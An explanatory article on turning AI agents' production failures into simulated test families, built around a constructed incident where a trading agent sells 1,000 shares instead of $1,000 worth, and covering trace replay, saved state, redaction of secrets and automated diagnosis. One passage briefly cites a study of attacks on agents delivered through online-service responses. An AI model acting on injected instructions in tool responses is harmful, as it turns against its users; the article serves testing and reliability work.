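# Turning production failures of AI agents into families of simulated tests

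## Why one recorded failure is not enough of a test

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a database or a payment service. The model reads a request, picks a tool and writes the arguments for the call. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the response, and the model decides on the next step. In production, the live service with real users and data, a mistake can move money or delete files before anyone notices. Developers need a test to keep that mistake out of the next release, and such a test is harder to build for an agent than for ordinary software.

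A trace records the messages, model outputs, tool calls and tool responses of one run, in order. A production failure is a run in the live service that ended in a wrong result or a harmful action, whether or not any software reported an error. The final message in a trace can be wrong about the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its trace with "Your flight has been booked", though the result depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A scenario is a test situation made up of a starting state, a user with a goal, the tools available, and a rule for passing.

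### A trade of the wrong size

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) released six small agent incidents as a benchmark. In one, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 of stock. The agent works in three steps: a model call plans the order, a tool places it, and a second model call writes the reply. The planning call copies 1000 into the field for the number of shares instead of dividing it by the share price. At $190 a share, the agent should sell about five shares, but it sells 1,000, worth about $190,000.

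Chawla and Koul invented this incident for their benchmark, which they call small and self-constructed, and they used a fixed program in place of the language model. But the incident follows a documented type of failure, in which the check before an action is missing or weak. The same benchmark includes an agent that sets a refund amount to the order number and another that sends an invoice in the wrong currency.

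In *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), a talk on the same example, Chawla and Koul add that the broker's system accepts the order in 30 milliseconds with its normal success code, no exception and no alert. These too are details of the scenario, but they are plausible because the order tool received a valid number that meant the wrong thing.

### Why a rerun often comes back clean

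Programmers typically respond to a bug by writing a test that exposes it, fixing the code, and rerunning the test after every later change. This works well when the same code gives the same result on the same input, but agents often don't.

The model's output varies from run to run. Developers can turn off deliberate randomness by setting to zero the model's temperature, which controls how freely it picks among likely words, but some variation remains. A hosted service may process a request together with other customers' traffic, which can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers and so slightly shift the model's scores for possible next words. If two words are nearly tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives variable output as the reason traditional software testing is insufficient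 for such systems.

Several studies have measured how much an agent's behavior varies between runs on the same input. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models and reports that all four behaved inconsistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent, produced 2.3 different action sequences on average, and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, 22.5 percent of model-task pairs had both successful and failed runs. Stronger models vary less, but a single run can still mislead. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), models looked for the causes of software faults in three passes over the same cases. The share of cases solved in some passes but not all was 32–36 percent with a weaker model and 7–8 percent with a stronger one.

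Suppose the trading agent confuses dollars with shares once in every twenty such requests, and that runs are independent. The chance that ten reruns all come out right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A developer who changes the prompt, tries the request ten times and sees ten correct orders has learned very little, since the old prompt would have done the same more often than not. The developer would need 59 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

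Consistent behavior doesn't prove that an agent works correctly either. Of the 61 task-model pairs with consistent behavior on the hard tasks in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, 52 were scored as wrong.

Tools add a source of change outside the model. The day after the bad trade, Acme (the company in the example) may trade at a different price, the account holds fewer shares, and the broker may have updated its software. Feyzkhanov (2026), who works for the benchmark vendor Snorkel AI, makes this point in *From Agent Traces to Agent Simulations* about comparing versions of an agent on live traffic. The database state and tool versions differ each time, so the agent versions are not tested under the same conditions. Rerunning the trade live would also place a second order.

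A mistake can affect more steps in a longer run. The trading error arises in the planning call and does its damage one step later, in the order tool, and the closing message to the user may read like any other confirmation. Retries can also change how many times a step occurs. Chawla and Koul therefore treat a failure as a path through many model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, which a rerun seldom repeats. According to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), this variation makes production failures "intermittent and difficult to trace" for the people on call.

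### What a fix for one request leaves open

Even if the developers can reproduce the bad order at will, they have only one request to test against. The repair in the benchmark is a cap on the value of an order. Suppose the cap is $100,000. It blocks the $190,000 order, and the test passes. But if the next customer asks to sell about $500 of Acme and the agent enters 500 as the quantity, an order for $95,000 goes through. If another customer asks to sell $1,000 of a stock that trades at $12, the same mistake produces a $12,000 order, which is far below the cap but still twelve times too large. A cap low enough to stop both orders would also block a customer who owns 1,000 shares of Acme and does want to sell them all.

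A fix in the prompt has the same weakness. An added line about converting dollar amounts may work for "$1,000 of stock" but fail for "about a grand's worth" or "enough to cover my rent, which is $1,000". Rerunning the original request would not reveal those failures. In Chawla and Koul's benchmark, 110 of 192 deliberately altered safeguards could not be reached by any test built from the recordings, because each recording exercises only one input.

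*ReliabilityBench* (2026) distinguishes an agent's consistency over repeated runs from its robustness to reworded requests and its tolerance of tool faults, such as timeouts and partial responses. Rerunning the recorded request, however often, measures only consistency. An agent may pass every rerun and still fail when the request is paraphrased.

### Replays, invented scenarios and families

After a failure, developers can run an exact replay, which repeats the recorded episode with some or all responses taken from the record. In the trading example, the record supplies the planning call's bad order, the repaired order tool actually runs against a safe copy of the broker, and the test passes if the tool rejects the order. This test takes few resources, repeats exactly, and shows whether the new code stops that particular order. It cannot show what a new model would do with the request, because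 the model's decision comes from the record, and it doesn't test the $500 order.

An invented scenario starts from someone's idea of what could go wrong. Its great advantage is that a team can write it before launch, for failures that have never happened. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends tests for tools that return errors, knowledge bases that return nothing, approvals that arrive late and data formats that change without notice. Recording each of these in production would take a long time, and the company would have to suffer every failure first.

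Invented tests may not reflect real use. OpenAI lists test sets that do not reproduce production traffic among the common mistakes, and Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match how people use the product. People also write tests for the errors they have thought of, and a team that had thought of the confusion between dollars and shares would probably have put a check in the order tool already.

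A scenario family starts from the recorded failure, called the seed failure, and adds variants that change some of its features while keeping its cause. In the trade, the user states a sum of money, the tool takes a number of shares, and nothing checks for the mismatch. The variants can change the sum, the wording, the stock and its price, or have the customer buy instead of sell. The developers then run the candidate version, meaning the new model, prompt or agent code they are considering for release, several times on each variant and let the model make its own decisions. A repair that depends on the number 1,000 or on one phrase will fail on at least one variant. It also makes sense to include a few requests that do name a number of shares. Anthropic advises testing both where a behavior should occur and where it should not, and without these requests an agent that refuses every large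 order would get a perfect score.

A family of tests has limits too. It covers one cause, so the trading family will never reveal an agent that deletes the wrong file. It also depends on the diagnosis. If the developers decided that the word "about" had confused the model, they would produce dozens of rewordings of "about", leave the share price at $190 throughout, and miss the orders that fall under the cap. The share of variants that an agent passes is not its success rate in production, because the developers, rather than real customers, determined the mix of variants. Much of the method's value also depends on whether the simulated tools and users are close enough to the real ones, which is a harder question.

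Replays, invented scenarios and test families do not replace one another. A team can keep the replay to check that the specific fix still works, use invented scenarios for failures that have not happened yet, and build families for failures serious enough to justify the work.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Rerunning old tests after a change is called regression testing, and it is as old as large software projects. Test amplification, which creates new tests from existing ones, is more recent. The usual example is DSpot, a tool for Java programs. *Automatic Test Improvement with DSpot* (Danglot, Vera-Pérez and colleagues, 2018) describes how the tool takes a developer's test and changes its inputs by adding one to a number or doubling it, altering a character in a text, or duplicating or removing a call. It then runs the program and writes the resulting values into the new test as the expected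 ones. It keeps the new tests that catch more deliberately planted faults than the old tests did. DSpot improved 26 of 40 sets of tests from ten open-source projects, and the projects' developers accepted 13 of the 19 improvements that the researchers proposed.

Two features of DSpot do not suit agents. First, it assumes that the program's current behavior is correct. That would be wrong for an agent that has just sold 190 times too much stock, so a scenario family needs a separate rule for passing. Second, DSpot runs each new test three times and discards it if it fails even once, because unstable tests are a nuisance to programmers, but developers testing an agent are partly trying to measure that instability.

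The closer precedent comes from self-driving cars. *How simulation turns one flashing yellow light into thousands of hours* (Waymo, 2017) describes how the company rebuilt one left turn in Mesa, Arizona, in simulation, drove it again after each software change, and varied it into thousands of versions. Waymo (2022) reports that it later also drew test situations from police accident databases and dash-cam recordings of crashes. According to Waymo (2026), its newest simulator can follow a real event and then continue with generated camera images.

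### Current practice

Turning agents' production failures into tests is now common engineering advice. AWS tells teams to keep known failures as regression tests, add to them after each production incident, and block a release if the agent gets worse at handling them. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and converting user-reported failures into test cases. OpenAI advises developers to log everything so that they can search the logs for test cases later, and its *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* explains how to use traces and feedback to create tests that developers can rerun. Wilinski and Balocco (2025) describe the same practice at Zapier, whose customers build their own agents, in *Turning Fails into Features*, and caution that narrow tests can mislead a team choosing between models. *Automated structural testing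 of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends running the tests after any change to the prompt, tools, knowledge base or model.

This advice comes from experience, and much of it from companies that sell models, cloud services or benchmarks. It is good evidence of what practitioners recommend and weaker evidence of how many failures the tests prevent. Much of it also stops at a single test for each incident. Growing that test into a family takes more work, in this order:

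1. Record: the developers capture the failed run in enough detail to run it again.
2. Diagnose: they find what produced the failure and write it down as a cause pattern, a short description of the conditions that every variant must keep.
3. Vary: they change the other features of the seed failure to produce the variants.
4. Simulate: programs or language models stand in for the real tools and the real user, so that the candidate version can act without doing harm.
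5. Score: the developers run each variant several times and check the results against its rule for passing.
6. Decide: they compare the candidate version with the current one and release it, repair it or hold it back.

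## Recording a failure so that it can be rerun

To reproduce the bad trade, developers need the faulty order itself, because the model may well write a correct one if they ask again. They also need the conditions under which the agent wrote it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, an IBM protocol for repeating the runs of financial agents, lists what a replay has to specify: the input, the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the stopping rule, the state of the environment, and the parser, which is the code that turns the model's text into a decision. Chawla and Koul add the build number of the agent's software and any documents that the agent retrieved. For the constructed trading example, that comes to the following:

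| What to save | In the trading example |
|---|---|
| Messages | The request to sell about $1,000 of Acme, any earlier turns, and the closing reply |
| Model and settings | The exact model version, and the temperature and other settings sent with each call |
| Agent software | The build number, prompt, tool definitions, parser and stopping rule |
| Tool calls and responses | The order for 1,000 shares, the broker's success code, and any errors or retries |
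| Outside state | The $190 share price, the customer's holdings and the time of the order |

Many teams' logs appear to cover this list but have gaps. Khatchadourian found several in his own experiments. The logs showed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent that setting, so the provider's default applied. When the parser could not find a decision in the model's text, the software filled in a default one, and nothing in the logs distinguishes these from real decisions. The software had also rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool outputs in cases where the decision changed between runs, which are the cases a developer would most want to study.

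A list of tool names isn't enough either. In *DFAH-Bench*, a later study (Khatchadourian, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 worked through each synthetic finance case three times. On average, 69 percent of Terra's runs and 67 percent of Sonnet's followed the most common sequence of tool names for their case. When the arguments had to match too, the figures fell to about 52 and 45 percent. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. Two runs found an entry summarizing 50 earlier cases, but the other searched for earlier fixes under a different term and found nothing. For the trade, a log of tool names would look the same whether the agent sold five shares or 1,000.

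A record can also lose calls without anyone noticing. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all of them from the records of 48 runs. The damaged records still passed a format check, and repeated runs still agreed perfectly because each had lost the same calls. A check for required tools caught only the 24 runs in which the task required any. Comparing the records with a separate list kept by the component that executed the calls caught all 48. The broker's order log could serve as that list for the trading agent.

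### Outside state expires

The hardest item in the table to save is the outside state. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has an agent that investigates outages by searching measurements, logs and other monitoring data from a customer's systems. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes how the company first tried to test changes to the agent by rerunning live investigations. But the customers' systems kept changing, and the team could not replay an investigation once its monitoring data had expired. A log of the original run would have been little help, because it contains answers only to the old version's queries, and a new version may make different ones.

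Datadog solved this by saving a snapshot with each test case, alongside the known cause of the outage. If a program had crashed for lack of memory, the snapshot would preserve the queries for the memory readings, the program's logs and the recent software updates, and how these signals were related. The early snapshots covered only signals tied to the cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. Barton compares this to an open-book exam with only the relevant pages. The team then widened the snapshots to include components that weren't involved in the failure but shared a platform or team, or had a similar name.

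The team could no longer widen many of the old snapshots because the data behind them was gone. It discarded many cases and built replacements, which reduced the number of cases by 35 percent and the pass rate by roughly 11 percent. Barton says the new set predicts how the agent behaves in production, but this is the company's judgment of its own product. Developers have to decide what to save before they know what will fail. Saving only Acme's price would let them replay the old order, but a new version of the agent might look up the customer's cash balance or compare two stocks. A more useful snapshot would include the whole account and the other prices at that moment.

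### How Chronicle replays a run

Chronicle, the program that Chawla and Koul released with their six incidents, records an agent at its boundaries, where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. These are the points where a rerun can turn out differently. The developer marks each one with a line of code, which lets Chronicle capture steps that a recorder of network traffic would miss, such as a document search inside the agent's own program.

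Each time the agent passes a boundary, Chronicle stores an envelope with the input, the output, and details such as the model version and settings. The envelope never changes after that. Its label consists of the boundary's name and a count, so the trade leaves three envelopes:

- agent[1] is the planning call. The user's request goes in, and an order for 1,000 shares comes out.
- place_order[1] is the tool call. The order goes in, and the broker's confirmation comes out.
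- agent[2] is the closing call. The confirmation goes in, and the reply to the user comes out.

A developer can trace the error by working backward from the harmful action. The order tool received the number 1,000, which already appears in the output of the planning call.

In a full replay, every boundary returns its stored output. The replay calls no model and sells no shares, but it does run the ordinary code between the boundaries, so it can reveal errors there. It can't test a repaired order tool, because it never runs the tool.

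Cut-point replay solves this by letting the developer choose which steps run live with new code, while the rest still come from the record. The test of the repaired order tool goes like this:

1. Chronicle returns the recorded output of agent[1], the order for 1,000 shares.
2. The repaired place_order runs live and receives that order.
3. agent[2] runs live and writes a reply based on the tool's new response.
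4. The test checks that the tool blocked the order and sold no shares.

The test does not depend on the model making the mistake again. The live step still needs a safe copy of the broker, because place_order will try to sell the shares if the repair fails.

Chronicle also counts how many times the agent reaches each replayed boundary. If new code adds a loop or drops a retry, the count no longer matches the record. The replay then stops with an error, so the developers know they need a new recording.

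### What the tests caught

Chawla and Koul ran the tests on three versions of the code for each of the six incidents: the faulty tool, the repaired tool, and a version with a harmless edit. In all six, the faulty version failed and the other two passed. When every step was replayed from the record, all three versions failed because the replay always returned the old unsafe result. Recording added 23 microseconds per boundary, which is negligible next to a model call. The same people wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests, so these results show that the mechanism works, but not how many faults it would catch elsewhere.

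A harder trial used 192 safeguards that Chawla and Koul altered through small mechanical changes, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests caught 51, while tests that took every step from the record caught none. Another 31 altered versions still blocked the action and changed only details that the tests ignore, such as a status label.

No test built from these recordings could detect the remaining 110 changes. Some were in code that the recorded input never reached, and others made no difference to the guard's decision on that input. For example, if someone accidentally raises the cap on the trading agent's orders from $100,000 to $150,000, the tool still blocks the recorded $190,000 order and the test passes. An order worth $120,000 would reveal the change. Any method that tests only one recorded input has this limit, so the 110 undetected changes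 don't show a fault in Chronicle.

The benchmark used a fixed program in place of the model, so the results do not show how well Chronicle reproduces runs with a real model, whose output can vary. Each incident has only three steps, without loops, retries or cooperating agents. Chronicle does not record tool calls that run in parallel, and it cannot yet repeat an error that a tool raised in the original run. If the developer forgets to mark a boundary, that step runs live without any warning.

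The count check also misses changes in order. Suppose an agent verifies a customer's identity and then sends the account details, and both steps come from the record. If new code sends the details first, each boundary still has one call, and the replay continues as if nothing had changed. Chawla and Koul say that a check on the sequence of calls would close this gap with little overhead, but the version they tested does not have one.

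The recording is less useful for testing a new model. The developers can run agent[1] live, but the new model might look up Acme's share price before it places an order, and the old agent never looked it up. Khatchadourian notes that stored responses are not enough when the agent makes different calls, and that the test needs a rule for handling them. A tool simulator, which may be a language model, can supply the missing answers.

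### State that the record leaves out

An envelope can faithfully replace a step only if the step's output depends on the recorded input alone. Many steps also depend on a clock, a database or a random number. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured the effect of such dependencies on 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone, music and payment apps. They reran the recorded code without calling a model. When they used the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched the record in printed output, database changes and test result. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

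Most of this difference came from text about the expiry of login tokens, the temporary codes that keep a user signed in. When Liu and Lu compared only the database changes and the test result, the figures were 66 and 70. A test that checks only the final database therefore needs a much less exact replay than one that continues with a live agent, which might react to the changed text.

But two reconstructions of a run can match on every check and still behave differently afterward. Liu and Lu ran the same extra program on two such reconstructions. It logged out and then tried to change the user's playlists with an earlier login token. The app refused the change in one reconstruction because the logout had cancelled that token, but allowed it in the other, where the logout had cancelled a different one. The checks had not covered whether the two tokens were the same.

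Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar problem in a test environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times, starting from the same random seed. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference.

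Developers should therefore compare a restored run with the original, since restored copies that share the same omission will match each other. It is still unclear how much these gaps matter to an agent, because neither experiment had a live model making decisions. They matter little for the test of the trading cap, which needs only one order and one price, but more if the developers want to restart an agent halfway through a long session.

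### Selecting the relevant requests

A production record may also contain far more than a test needs. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)*, by You, Dong and colleagues (2026), describes NL2Test, a tool that researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance built to turn recorded network traffic into tests. It tests ordinary web services rather than agents, but developers who build tests from an agent's record face some of the same problems.

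NL2Test takes a short description of what a user did and the traffic recorded while someone did it. In one example, a user saves a hashtag as a favorite and then checks that it appears in their profile. These actions produce requests for images, background updates and logs along with the few that matter. NL2Test first removes obvious noise with fixed rules, keeping any request it cannot confidently classify. A language model then matches the steps in the description to the remaining requests, in their original order.

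Next, the tool has to replace values that were valid only during the recording, such as user numbers and session tokens. A language model picks out likely fields, and ordinary code searches the earlier responses for the same value. If the code finds a match, the model checks whether both fields refer to the same thing. If they do, the test can take a fresh value from the earlier response each time it runs. Matching values alone would be risky. In the trade, the user's request and the order both contain 1,000, but the first is a sum of money and the second is a number of shares.

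Of the tests generated for 51 scenarios from the company, 42 matched the ones senior engineers had written, and 50 were usable, some after small edits. The one complete failure was a scenario with 307 recorded requests, of which two mattered. The user had repeatedly triggered the same type of request, and the model picked the wrong steps. Some of the usable tests checked too little. In a scenario where the user searched for the game "Dota2", the generated test checked only that the results list was not empty, while the engineers' test also checked for the game's name.

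Engineers adopted 2,730 (85.4 percent) of the 3,196 tests that NL2Test generated in the nine months after its introduction in March 2025. Adoption was much lower in some parts of the business, particularly where content changed in real time or services did not use standard web requests. All the evidence comes from one company. The tool also had a clear description of each scenario, whereas developers investigating a production failure may have only a customer's complaint.

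NL2Test removes noise, while Datadog had to add it. This difference makes sense because a fixed test of a web service needs only the requests it will repeat, but an agent has to find the relevant information among everything else it can see. Developers building an agent test can remove traffic that the agent never saw and could not have looked up, but they should keep irrelevant search results, old messages and failed calls that were available to it, since these may have contributed to the failure.

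### Personal data and secrets

These recordings create a privacy problem. The trace of the trade contains a customer's account number and holdings, and perhaps a token that gives access to the account. Agents also copy secrets into their own messages and tool arguments. *Soei* (2026), which describes a recording system for coding agents, reports strings resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were prompts from a person, and in the rest the agent had repeated the strings.

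*Soei* and Chronicle both remove secrets from records before storing them, and a search of *Soei*'s stored version found none. Cleaning up a record later is less reliable. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports 62 different access keys in the hidden reasoning data of publicly shared agent sessions. Some secrets may have remained there after users cleaned the visible text.

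Redaction can also remove the evidence a test needs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, studied this with synthetic data-processing jobs. In one, a customer asks for their records and the system returns 16 records that belong to someone else. To diagnose the fault, an engineer needs to know that the two customers differ, but not who they are. Standard redaction replaced both identities with the same kind of placeholder or deleted the fields, so the engineer could not compare them.

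A diagnostic program working from these redacted records produced a correct result in 140 of 210 faulty runs. It missed all 60 faults that involved the wrong customer's data. The redaction also protected customers poorly. An automated search could single out the right customer in more than 220 of 240 runs because some identifiers remained, such as an encoded email address in a notification.

Two other methods worked better. One replaced each identity with the same pseudonym throughout a run, so the record might show that customer P requested customer Q's data. The other removed the identities but stated whether the person requesting the records owned them. With either method, the program produced correct results in all 210 faulty runs, and the search identified nobody. A second, separately written program succeeded in all 42 of its test cases with pseudonyms and in 39 with the stated comparisons.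 Xu and colleagues designed the pseudonyms around the identifier formats in their own data, so the method might miss identifiers in real records.

Numbers can also identify people. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could pick out the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever redaction method was used. Removing certain counts from the version with stated comparisons stopped this attack without reducing the number of successful repairs.

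In the trade example, replacing the account with a consistent pseudonym would do no harm, but replacing every amount with "[number]" would hide the confusion between dollars and shares. Changing the numbers can also alter the test. If a redaction tool changed both the $1,000 and the 1,000 shares to 400, the mistake would still be visible, but the order would be worth $76,000 and would pass under a $100,000 cap. Before deleting the original record, developers should therefore run the redacted test on both the faulty and the repaired code to check that the first still fails and the second still passes.

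## Finding the cause that every variant must keep

In the bad trade, the agent ordered 1,000 shares when the customer wanted about five. That symptom could have several causes, and each calls for a different family of tests. The model may have confused dollars with shares. It may have divided correctly but used a stale price, if the price service still listed Acme at $1 a share. Or the order tool's description may have listed the field as "amount" without a unit, so a sum in dollars looked like a reasonable entry.

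| Possible cause | What the record would show | What the variants should change |
|---|---|---|
| The model confuses dollars with shares | No division before the order, although the tool's description is clear | The sum, the wording and the share price |
| The price is stale | A price lookup that returned $1, followed by a correct division | The age of the quote and how far the price has moved since |
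| The tool's description is misleading | A field named "amount" with no unit | The requests that use this field, and other fields without units |

A family of tests built from the symptom alone might contain dozens of requests to sell stock, all with an up-to-date price. If a stale price had caused the failure, the faulty agent could pass every test.

Chawla and Koul wrote the confusion of dollars with shares into their constructed incident, so its cause is known. The cause of a real failure has to be worked out, and the evidence may lie far from the damage. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. Similar logs can also have different explanations. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026), an early design for testing drones in simulation, points out that the same flight data can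 have different causes depending on the phase of the mission, the controller's mode and the environment.

### Reading and classifying the trace

The simplest method is for an engineer to read the trace and mark where the run went wrong, but even careful readers disagree. Several people labeled the logs in Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, and settled their differences by discussion. They were unsure about 15–30 percent of their labels and at first disagreed on about 20 percent. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and doubted the label in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step.

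A language model can read far more traces than an engineer can. In *AI Agent Failure Detection and Root Cause Analysis with Strands Evals*, Chen, Farntrog and colleagues describe an Amazon tool that uses one pass to find nine kinds of failure in traces and a second to work out which failures led to others. In their example, a research agent called a search tool without a required parameter, the search failed, and the agent answered from general knowledge. The Amazon tool classed the faulty call as the primary failure and recommended a clearer tool description. It classed the unsupported answer as secondary and recommended a new instruction in the system prompt. The post does not measure how often such diagnoses are right.

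Other methods give the model more structure. AgentRx, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes, has a language model write rules that a correct run should satisfy and then checks each step against them. For the trade, a rule that the order's value must be close to the requested sum would flag the planning call. *DeFA* (2026) maps how errors pass between steps. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA traced the error to step 16, as the human annotators had. Its model considers whether a correct action at that step would have prevented the failure, but DeFA does not run the corrected version.

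Developers can also sort failures using a taxonomy, a fixed list of types. A widely used one by Cemri and colleagues (2025) has 14 types, drawn from 150 traces. Chawla and Koul place their six incidents mostly in its category for missing or weak checks. This category can help a team see that it has a recurring problem with checks, but it is too broad for writing variants. The trade and the refund set to an order number both lack a check, but a test with different share prices would be useless for the refund.

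A category can also describe something that went wrong without causing the failure. Cemri and colleagues, for example, found verification failures in many successful runs. Counts of categories can also mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that responses from online services carried 84.9 percent of the successful attacks. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6 percent of the classified tasks delivered their attack that way.

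TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) combines traces with a detailed taxonomy of reasoning, planning and execution errors. According to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), the models tested on TRAIL "failed significantly at automated debugging".

### Changing one thing and running again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They propose an intervention instead, which restores the agent to a point in the failed run, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the agent continue. If the failure disappears much more often than in reruns without the change, this supports the diagnosis.

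Suppose a live model, rather than Chawla and Koul's fixed program, makes the planning call and repeats the mistake in most reruns of this request. The developers restore the messages, account and price to their state before that call, connect the agent to a safe copy of the broker, and run each condition 20 times. The counts below are hypothetical.

| Change before the planning call | Wrong orders in 20 runs |
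|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Remove the word "about" from the request | 17 |
| Add a fresh price quote of $190 | 15 |
| Describe the tool's field as "number of shares, not dollars" | 14 |
| Add "which is about five shares" to the request | 0 |

Differences of one or two wrong orders could easily be due to chance, so these results don't support the word "about", a stale price or the tool's description as the cause. The failure disappears only when the customer supplies the conversion. This suggests the model can fill in the order correctly but fails to convert dollars into shares.

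The agent gets the order right in four of the unchanged runs, so with only one run per condition, a correct order after an edit would be weak evidence that the edit made the difference. Rare failures need many more runs. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoided this problem by testing only stable failures. Each agent had to fail at least two of three attempts at the task, and then succeed in no more than one of five restarts.

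The same method can locate the responsible step. In the trade, replacing the planning call's output with an order for five shares prevents the loss. Changing the closing message does not, because the sale has already happened. Canale and Soulis measure the effect of such a replacement as follows:

effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after replaying the original action

Each rate comes from five continuations by the same agent. If all five succeed after the replacement and only one succeeds after the original action, the effect is 80 percentage points. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agents' own actions at random steps, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded without any correction. A method that skipped this comparison would have attributed those successes to the diagnosis.

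The developers must also keep the agent's history consistent with the state of its tools. Suppose they restart the trade after the sale and edit the messages to show an order for five shares. If the simulated account still shows 1,000 shares gone, the agent faces a contradiction that never occurred in production. They should either restart before the sale or correct the account too.

DoVer automates this kind of test. It splits a failed run into separate attempts, has a language model propose a faulty step in each, and edits the plan or instruction at that step. It then continues the run three times. It counts the diagnosis as validated if at least two continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit at least twice but made little progress. In one refuted case, DoVer had blamed a browsing agent for not finding a file and told it to open the file, which the agent had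 already done.

On two sets of tasks from Who&When, these tests validated 15–16 percent of the diagnoses and refuted 14–21 percent. Most of the others were inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the edited instruction. On a set of easier tasks, the tests validated 35 percent. DoVer's rule does not account for how often reruns would succeed without the edit, so some of the diagnoses may have been validated by luck.

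*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the outcome of the rerun to revise the diagnosis. On four benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than the other methods tested with the same diagnosing model, especially in traces with structured tool calls.

### How accurate automatic diagnosis is

Researchers usually report step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method names the same step as the annotators. The first methods tested on the two parts of Who&When reached 25.5 and 8.8 percent (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*). Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on the harder part from 6 to 24 percent by numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidance to the prompt. Label quality also made a large difference. GPT-5 averaged 53 percent on the 15 cases whose labels Ma and colleagues trusted,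 and 7 percent on the 14 they doubted.

High scores can be just as misleading. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always names the last step was right 67–96 percent of the time. Many of these failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early, and the usual label for an omission is a step near the end. Of their own 596 failed customer-service runs, only 66 had a step that replay could confirm put the goal out of reach. On failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than chance. The trade has a step that put the goal out of reach, because the agent cannot take back the sale, but a run in which the agent forgets to place an order may not have one.

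Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the annotators' labels with a measurement. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt its working state after different steps, and let it continue many times from each state. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that state, and the decisive step is the one where this chance falls most. In one run, successful continuations fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program.

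Four language models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, then read the same runs and looked for the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66 percent of the steps they marked. The two GPT-6 models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did somewhat better, but Shen and colleagues tested 10 of the annotator's marked steps and found that the chance of success did not fall at 5 of them.

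These figures probably make the models look worse than they are, because the decisive step is hard to measure. The method for locating it used an average of 331 continuations per failed run. When Shen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data based on their curves, it found the exact step only 28 percent of the time. They also chose tasks that the agent sometimes solved, which leaves out failures that happen every time.

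Canale and Soulis got more encouraging results by asking for a repair instead of a label. They gave 13 recent models 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop and told them that each run had failed, but not why. For each run, the model had to choose one step and supply a single replacement action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over replaying the original action, with a 95 percent interval of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the smallest gain, 32.3 points, which rose to 47.4 when it had more room to reason. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable, and there were five failures that no model could repair.

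This test gave credit for any repair that worked, even if it came after the original mistake. The failures were also stable, and the outcome often depended on a single overlooked fact. The models seem better at proposing a useful correction than at naming the exact step where a run went wrong.

But their individual answers varied. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step in 74 percent of them, and the effect of its repairs on the same failure differed by an average of 21 points between the two attempts. Some repairs also did harm. In one run, an agent sent an incomplete email. Most models rewrote the email, after which at least four of five continuations succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and none succeeded, although three of five did when the original refund was left in place. A team can reasonably use a language model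 to suggest causes, but it should test a suggested cause before building a family of tests on it.

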